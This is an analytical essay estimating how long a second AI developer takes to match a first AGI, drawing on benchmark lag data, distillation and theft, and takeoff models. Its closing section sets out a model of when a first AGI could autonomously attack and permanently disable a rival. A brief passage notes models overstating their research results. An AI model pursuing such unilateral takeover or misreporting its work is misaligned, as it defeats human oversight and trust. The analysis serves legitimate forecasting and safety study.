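The best-known races were between the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Achievement | First | Second | Lag |
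|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 or 22 November 1955 | 9 or 37 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human in space | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 or 20 February 1962 | 3 weeks or 10 months |

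Two of these races have two possible finishing dates, depending on what counts as a match. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviet Union didn't test a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one until 1955. Alan Shepard reached space three weeks after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, but no American orbited it until John Glenn's later flight. The choice of definition can change the lag by a factor of four or more, even for something as visible as a rocket launch.

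The lags also depended on government decisions. In September 1956 a US Army rocket flew high and fast enough that, with a live final stage, it could probably have put a satellite into orbit a year before Sputnik. But the government had given the satellite project to another team. The Soviet Union, wrecked by the war, made the atomic bomb a top priority only after Hiroshima. Its 49-month lag was closer to the time it takes to build a bomb from a late start than to the gap between two projects racing at full speed.

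There were also only two serious competitors, and the gap between first and second tends to shrink as more take part. If *n* projects finish at independent random times, each equally likely to fall anywhere in a ten-year period, the average gap between the first two is 10/(*n* + 1) years, or 40 months for two projects and a year for nine. Copying would shorten the gap further. But a list of races with a second finisher leaves out those in which no rival has caught up, such as the race to land people on the Moon. The United States did so in 1969, and no other country has done it since.

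Cases of near-simultaneous invention have the opposite bias. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their papers for the telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. This is good evidence that several people are often in a position to reach the same idea at once, but a list that includes only coincidences can't show how common they are. People who share an idea can also take different amounts of time to make it work. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran experimental jet engines in 1937, but the first British jet aircraft flew almost 21 months after the first German one.

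These cases all fit Bostrom's range, but it is wide enough to fit almost any case. The record of AI developers is a better guide to AGI, because they are trying to build it and have already matched each other many times.

### When a second AI developer caught up

Somebody has to decide when one AI model has matched another. The usual way is to combine results from many tests into a single index. On the index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5 scores 150. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he looks back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had an equal or higher score. For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier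 are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The table lists some new levels of ability and the next developer to reach each. Most of the dates are public release dates.

| Level | First developer | Second developer | Lag | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 14 March 2023 | Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus), 4 March 2024 | 12 months | Published test results and users' blind votes |
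| First reasoning models | OpenAI (o1-preview), 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek (R1), 20 January 2025 | 130 days | Artificial Analysis index |
| o3 | OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | xAI (Grok 4), 9 July 2025 | 84 days | Epoch AI index |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | 2 days | Same six problems |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3 Pro), 18 November 2025 | 103 days | Epoch AI index |
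| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5.2), 11 December 2025 | 23 days | Epoch AI index |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind, 19 February 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Pro), 5 March 2026 | 14 days | Epoch AI index |
| Large jump in hacking ability | Anthropic (Mythos Preview), April 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5), 23 April 2026 | Under a month | AISI's tests |

GPT-4 kept its lead the longest. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 with test scores slightly above GPT-4's, but the public couldn't use it until February 2024, so the lag could also be counted as nine months (to the announcement) or eleven (to the release). Since then, no lag in the table has been much longer than four months.

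As with the hydrogen bomb, the gap for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, depends on which versions count as finished. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, and the full R1 after 130 days. But OpenAI released the full o1 to developers on 17 December 2024, only 34 days before R1. OpenAI also took the next step beyond o1, announcing the better o3 on 20 December, a month before R1 appeared.

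I would not read much into the shortest lags. The two days between the olympiad results only separate two announcements about the same contest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro are about one point apart on Epoch AI's index, and each score has a margin of error of several points. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so one point represents nearly four weeks of progress. A measured lag of 14 days could really be zero or a few months.

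The leading company also keeps changing, which a single date for each achievement can't show. OpenAI led Epoch AI's index in August 2025, Google in November and OpenAI again in December. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored within a point of each other. In April the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about three points apart, or less than three months of average progress. By 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the index Raschka uses.

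### One model, lags of two to eight months

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters.

- On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.
- *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, pairs it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and puts it 2.2 months behind.
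- On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.
- In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and hadn't been the best hacker even when it was new.
- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

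CAISI borrowed its method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. On the resulting scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

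The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varied widely by test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, they scored 97% and 100%, which is too close to the maximum to show how far apart they are. On a private test that involves rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, or train on the answers by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds that open models are roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. I give CAISI's eight months more weight than DeepSeek's two, because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results. But CAISI's figure is an average over five fields, and a rival could be much closer in the field that matters.

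The same problem makes percentages misleading. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Even a small difference in score can amount to a lead of several months if the leader needed that long to gain it.

### Open-weight and Chinese models in late 2026

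On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days, because Kimi had stayed the same, and it will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. If open developers release a new model every four months and each is two months behind on its first day, the lag will swing between two and six months even though open developers are neither catching up nor falling further behind. Two measurements made at different points in the cycle could easily suggest a false trend.

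Other general measures give similar figures. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, using data from the evaluation group METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete in half of their attempts.

Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, but at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to gain that much. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The discrepancy may arise partly because the frontier moves in jumps. If the best closed model goes from 150 to 153 in one release, an open model that later scores 151 is matched to that release, although closed developers could probably have reached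 151 some time earlier. Measuring the lag from the first model with an equal or higher score can therefore make it too short.

Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability, at least by Epoch AI's measures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

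AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was about four months behind on 70 short tasks that each require a particular skill. It was nearly seven months behind on a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI trusts the longer tests less because it has fewer of them, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. But the ability to follow a long plan is a large part of what a rival has to match for AGI.

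AISI warned that its July result couldn't be used to predict when open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. Five months earlier, the company had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so.

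That would put the lag just below Amodei's range, while Barry's six to seven months is at the bottom of it. The two results are compatible, because a model can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview without doing it equally well. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model did about as well as Anthropic's, which dates from June, on AISI's newer and better-defended test networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so this lag is about four or five months. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

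The open-weight gap and the US–China gap are different measurements, though people often treat them as the same because the strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter, published a guess that a gap previously estimated at six to nine months had shrunk to three to five.

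Moonshot let people use K3 on 16 July and promised its weights for 27 July. Raschka counts from the release of GPT-5.5 to the later date, which gives a lag of 95 days. The earlier date is the right one for measuring the gap between American and Chinese developers, and it reduces the lag to 84 days.

In *Prediction*, a June 2026 post for the AI company Doubleword, Dborin extended the shrinking gap on one index and got a gap of zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that same day. Dborin's post also included a reason to doubt the projection, since the average gap over 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months.

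By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can do doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but I wouldn't count on that.

### What public releases hide

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is the gap between public releases, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the releases are three months apart, and the leader waited six months and the follower one, the follower is eight months behind.

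OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Grok 4 matched o3 on Epoch AI's index 84 days after that release, or 201 days after the announcement. Even the 201-day figure is an inexact measure of the lag, because the o3 that OpenAI released wasn't quite the model it had announced, and xAI must also have had Grok 4 for some time before releasing it.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly but gave it only to selected organisations, to find and fix security flaws. A comparison of publicly available models would leave it out and make rivals look closer behind than they were.

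A project that had built AGI would have stronger reasons for secrecy than a company with a slightly better chatbot. It could use the AGI for its own research, and a government might forbid it to release the model. The time between public releases could then become nearly useless for measuring how far one project is ahead of another. It could overstate or understate the real lead, and a rival that had secretly finished first would appear to be behind.

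### Whether new arrivals are speeding up

titotal expects AGIs to follow the first at a possibly accelerating rate. One way to look for such a pattern is to count the models trained with more than some fixed amount of computation. A common threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. GPT-4 was probably the first model above it, in March 2023, and by mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30.

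In the 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above the threshold by the end of 2028, with each year adding more than the one before. But their median forecast for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far stays between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028.

The counts follow different trends because the fixed threshold gets cheaper to cross every year, while the largest training run keeps getting larger. Many new models above 10^25 operations show that GPT-4's budget has become ordinary, but they don't show that the leader has more competitors.

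Computation is also a poor measure of ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and its original version scores 126 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took only 5.8 × 10^24 and scores 148. The threshold would count GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is much stronger.

So it is better to count the developers that have reached a given level of ability. This table uses GPT-5's score of 150 as that level. It lists some of the developers in Epoch AI's data that reached it by April 2026, and how many points behind the leader each one was on the day it did.

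| Developer | Model | Release date | Days after GPT-5 | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 103 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 182 | 0.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 244 | 2.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 256 | 6.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 20 April 2026 | 256 | 7.6 |

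The intervals between arrivals are 103, 79, 62, 12 and 0 days. They shrink every time, which looks like good support for titotal, but this pattern depends on leaving out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 149.89 in November 2025 and missed a match by a tenth of a point. Given the margin of error, it should count as a match, and the intervals then become 103, 6, 135, 12 and 0 days. The later arrivals still cluster, but the intervals no longer shrink every time.

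More importantly, the later developers reached a level that the leader had already passed. When Alibaba matched GPT-5, the best model was 7.6 points ahead, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At least six developers had passed 150 by the end of April 2026, compared with one the previous August. But on both dates, at least four developers were within five points of the leader.

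If AGI followed this pattern, many newcomers would arrive within a year, and a few of them could compete with the first. The rest could do only what the first AGI could do on its first day. Those abilities might be enough to cause a disaster, but these newcomers would add less to the *N* in titotal's model than if each counted as one.

### Forecasts of the gap to a second AGI

Forecasters mostly try to predict when the first AGI will arrive, and few explicitly estimate how soon a second would follow. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes that, before AGI, the other leading American companies are three to nine months behind its fictional frontrunner. Kokotajlo's earlier sketch of a slow takeoff uses a similar lead of six months.

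The record since 2024 suggests a slightly shorter gap. If the first AGI is one more release in a steady series, like Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, I expect a second developer to match it within about four months, quite possibly within weeks. If it depends on a new method that others have to work out, GPT-4 and o1 are better precedents, and they suggest four months to a year. A rival already working on the same method could be faster, as DeepSeek was with its preview.

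These estimates are for public releases by separate developers at the pace of 2023 to 2026. The first developer could have another AGI sooner, and secrecy could add many months to the true lag. An AGI that speeds up research would also change the pace. We can't estimate from the precedents by how much, because none of these models could take over most of its developer's research.

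## What would shorten or lengthen the gap once AI does AI research

An AI that does most of its developer's research should greatly speed up that developer's progress. The effect on the gap between the first and second AGI depends mainly on when rivals get the same help. If all developers can use the research AI at the same time, a lag of months can shrink to days. If each has to build its own, the lag in months stays the same, but the leader gets much further ahead in ability.

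### What a three-month lag can turn into

Suppose two developers are on the same growth curve, three months apart, and ability doubles every 12 months. When the leader's ability is 100, the follower's is 84. A year later they are at 200 and 168. The lag is still three months and the leader is still 1.19 times as capable, although the difference has doubled from 16 to 32.

Suppose instead that an AI at level 100 is good enough to take over its developer's research, and that its level then doubles every month. The leader reaches level 100 in month 0 and the follower in month 3.

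| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 84 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 200 | 89 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 400 | 94 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 8 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 800 | 8 |

The follower is three months behind throughout. The multiple stops rising at 8 because both developers then double at the same rate, and it would rise further only if growth sped up again. With a doubling every week, a three-month lead would mean a multiple of about 8,000.

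If the leader instead sells its research AI from the first day, both developers double their capability every month. The leader stays 1.19 times as capable as the follower, which needs only about a week to reach the leader's present level. This is the same effect as the tailwind in Kokotajlo's correction. If the leader uses the AI privately for one month before selling it, it becomes 2.2 times as capable as the follower and stays there, with a lag of about five weeks.

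### How followers catch up

Much of what a follower needs is public. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given result 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two savings multiply, the requirement fell 44-fold, or halved about every 13 months. The largest of these models used about a two-millionth of GPT-4's training computation, so the rate may differ for frontier models.

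The fall in the computation needed helps late arrivals much more than it helps the second developer. At that rate, a developer that waits three years needs about 85% less computation, but one that waits three months needs only about 15% less.

Researchers who change employer can carry unpublished ideas with them. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, was the first company to match GPT-4 with a public release. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, and in April 2026 the laboratory's model, Muse Spark, came close to the leading models. Meta also spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres, so it is hard to say how much the new staff contributed. Hiring may help less once AI does the research, because a departing employee may not understand the latest discoveries.

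Rivals can also rediscover a method, which is easier once they know that it works. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed that the model improved with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more time to think, but didn't explain how to build such a model. DeepSeek and Moonshot both presented reasoning models about four months later. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Announcing an AGI would likewise show every other developer and investor that the goal was within reach, and the leader could avoid giving them this hint only by keeping the AGI secret.

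Distillation can be faster still. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. DeepSeek tested this on its own models in 2025 by training a much smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. The same small model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

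Developers have repeatedly accused others of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of this and suspected DeepSeek, and in April a committee of the US House of Representatives said DeepSeek had highly likely done it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

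These are accusations by a competitor that also campaigns for tighter controls on chip sales to China, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the copying passed on. But if Anthropic is right about MiniMax, distillation can begin almost as soon as a model is public, though not before, because the follower needs the model's answers. A developer that keeps its AGI for internal use is safe from distillation, but its model could still be stolen.

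*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would stop even a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. It says that AI companies are generally believed to be at level 2 or 3, and that a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to raise a company to level 4 or 5.

The known leaks and thefts are less dramatic than a state stealing an AGI. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model appeared online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. A rival has to build something with secrets like these before they can help it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

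But a stolen copy can soon fall behind. In the example with monthly doublings, a thief that couldn't improve the copy would be behind by a factor of 8 after three months. To keep up, the thief would need enough chips to do research with the stolen AI on the same scale as the original owner.

### What keeps followers behind

Computing power limits how many experiments a developer can run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

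(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By this formula, a developer with four times as much research compute as a rival, and equally good human staff, progresses about 1.9 times as fast (4 to the power of 0.45). If AI does all the research, the number of AI researchers also depends on the number of chips available to run them. Four times the chips then also provides four times the labour, so progress is four times as fast. In this example, the speed advantage from having more chips is about twice as large once AI does all the research. Each year, a follower with a quarter of the chips would fall behind by another nine months of progress at the leader's pace.

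Revenue partly determines who can buy those chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at these rates, one would have about three times the other's revenue after a year. Investors can make up the difference for a while, particularly if they think the smaller company is close to AGI.

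Export controls have the same effect on a whole country's developers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. But the seven-month average lag of Chinese models doesn't show how much of the delay comes from a lack of chips. The controls also don't hold back a second American company, which is the most likely builder of a second AGI, judging by the record so far.

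A leader can lengthen the gap by not releasing its best model. In the worked example, each of the first three months of private use adds almost one doubling to its lead over its rival. Companies already have models they haven't released. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's chart of its own progress, which includes an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

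Companies guard information about their progress too. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal data on how it develops models, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published some of OpenAI's measurements and acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands. Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's equivalent measurements.

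This kind of secrecy hides a lab's methods better than its success. METR could still publish its main conclusion, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, and every rival can learn from that where to invest.

### Which assumptions widen the gap

The best-known quantitative model of takeoff is Tom Davidson's, in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. It measures progress by the effective compute (software, chips and spending combined) that goes into the largest training run. Davidson defines takeoff as the period between when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and when it could automate all of them. His best guess is that the end point requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible.

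With human investment alone, a simple calculation has effective compute growing about threefold a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research brings that down to five, and the median over many uncertain settings is about three. Davidson then expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

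These calculations don't include rival developers, but they do show how much a lag would matter. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold at a steady rate over eight years, a developer with a three-month lead has 1.3 times the effective compute of its rival. If the same growth takes three years, the leader has 2.2 times as much, and if it takes one year, the leader has 10 times as much, which is a quarter of the total growth on a logarithmic scale.

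The gap also depends on where the growth comes from, and it widens most if progress comes mainly from software, which a leader can most easily keep to itself. Better chips help any developer that can buy them. In many of Davidson's fastest runs, effective compute jumps because somebody devotes a much larger share of the world's chips to one training run. A rich follower could do that as well as the leader, or even overtake it.

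With a fixed number of chips, better software alone might keep speeding up progress through a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) divides into three links in *Updates from METR report*. A more capable AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort (which also needs computation for experiments), and more effort produces a more capable AI. Progress accelerates only if the whole loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

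For example, suppose that each doubling of ability also doubles research effort, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

- If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and so on. On a smooth curve of this kind, a leader three months ahead starts out about 1.2 times as capable as its rival. It is 6 times as capable by the time it has improved a thousandfold, and 66 times after another five doublings.
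- If each doubling needs twice as much work, they all take 12 months and the leader stays 1.19 times as capable.
- If each needs three times as much, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and a three-month lead is worth less and less.

In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In the ten-year case, a three-month lead in the middle of the explosion would equal more than two years of progress at the old pace.

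A shortage of computation for experiments is the most likely thing to slow the loop. Davidson notes that AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress without running into such a shortage, which he thinks rules out the strongest versions of the argument that it will slow the loop. But he changed his view of the second link only slightly, because a shortage might appear later.

Improvements that work only on a large scale pose a related problem. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one that is 100,000 times larger. If many techniques are like this, part of the apparent progress in software depended on growing computing power, and would stop if that power stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because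 companies probably re-measure their progress every few months. It could still matter for followers, because one with few chips would gain only 10% from such a technique even if it knew every detail.

### Has the leader's research already sped up?

METR's assessment found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, on an internal version of Epoch AI's index. The uncertainty range given by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, runs from 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI.)

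Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be speeding up researchers' work if AI ability is improving twice as fast as before. Progress comes from more computation as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computation matter equally in finding better algorithms, the researchers' work must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because easy improvements run out sooner at the faster pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

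Other signs of a speed-up are easier to misread. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

If the leading companies alone had doubled their pace, a rival three months behind them in October 2025 would have been seven and a half months behind a year later. But the best open-weight model was about three months behind in October 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and 93 days behind in December 2026 by Raschka's. The two estimates used different indices. Both could also compare only released models, so the leading companies may have a growing lead that outsiders can't see. Among released models, at least, the followers seem to have sped up about as much as the leaders.

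Greater computing power may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli says METR attributes 80% of it to AI, but argues that a company whose researchers had become so productive would also have bought more computation for their experiments. Allowing for that cuts AI's share to less than half. Rivals with money can buy computation too, so this part of the speed-up gives Anthropic a less secure lead.

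Another possibility is that Anthropic adopted a method that OpenAI already had. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum writer's long-running thread, points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. On three of its four measures, Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. If each company has had the same one-time speed-up, OpenAI had it about a year before Anthropic and still didn't gain a lasting lead.

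This fits the public data, but METR had access to much more. It thinks Anthropic is still improving at the faster pace mainly because of AI, and METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the speed-up Anthropic could keep from a rival.

OpenAI's figures come from a different measurement, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next word or word fragment, then average the results (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

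The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's results on unseen text from its own codebase. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct continuation rose by about 2% a year before the bend and by about 17% a year after it.

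That doesn't mean the models are getting better at useful work seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the overall gain of the best open-weight models.

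The cause of the bend is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. If so, the bend may partly show OpenAI catching up with companies that hadn't had the same trouble. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it had little unseen text to test on.

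Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, the data wouldn't show OpenAI's lead in months. Companies use different test texts and divide text into pieces differently, so their losses aren't directly comparable. The curve can show whether one company is speeding up, but measuring the gap would require a second company's curve on the same test.

Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its research. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, it reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed an unusually strong model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computation and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive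 self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. Research may have sped up in the weeks between them, or AI may have been doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady as improvements got harder to find. If the October account is right and Anthropic was moving twice as fast because of its own AI, Google should have been losing ground. The November account, if right, means that at least two companies have the feedback loop, so it isn't a private advantage for either. We can't tell from either account how far apart the two companies are.

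In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can invent something a rival might keep secret. It asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

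The test covers only one discovery, so it can't show whether AI could lead a whole research programme. But models that fail it can still make human researchers much faster by writing code and running experiments, which is enough to produce the kind of speed-up METR describes. The result suggests that present models would be of little help to a follower trying to rediscover a leader's secret method from scratch, and that even a partial leak could save the follower a lot of time. A future AI that could pass such a test would help the leader find new methods, but once a rival had one too, those methods would be much harder to keep secret.

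## Whether a lead of weeks or months is enough to disable a rival

Secret methods can keep the first AGI ahead for a while, but to end up without rivals, it also has to stop the second before that one can protect itself. In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out when the first would have enough time to do this.

### Lag, attack and defence

In the simplest version of their model, there are only two AGIs. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second does nothing but prepare its defence. An attack disables the second AGI permanently, unless the defence is already finished, in which case the attack fails. The outcome could depend on four lengths of time:

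- Takeoff time runs from an AGI's creation until it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. A takeoff in this sense can end well before superintelligence.
- The lag is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time is how long an AGI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

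The first AGI's attack comes after its takeoff time plus the attack time. The second's defence is ready after the lag, its own takeoff time and the defence time. If both takeoffs last equally long, the first AGI wins alone when

attack time < lag + defence time.

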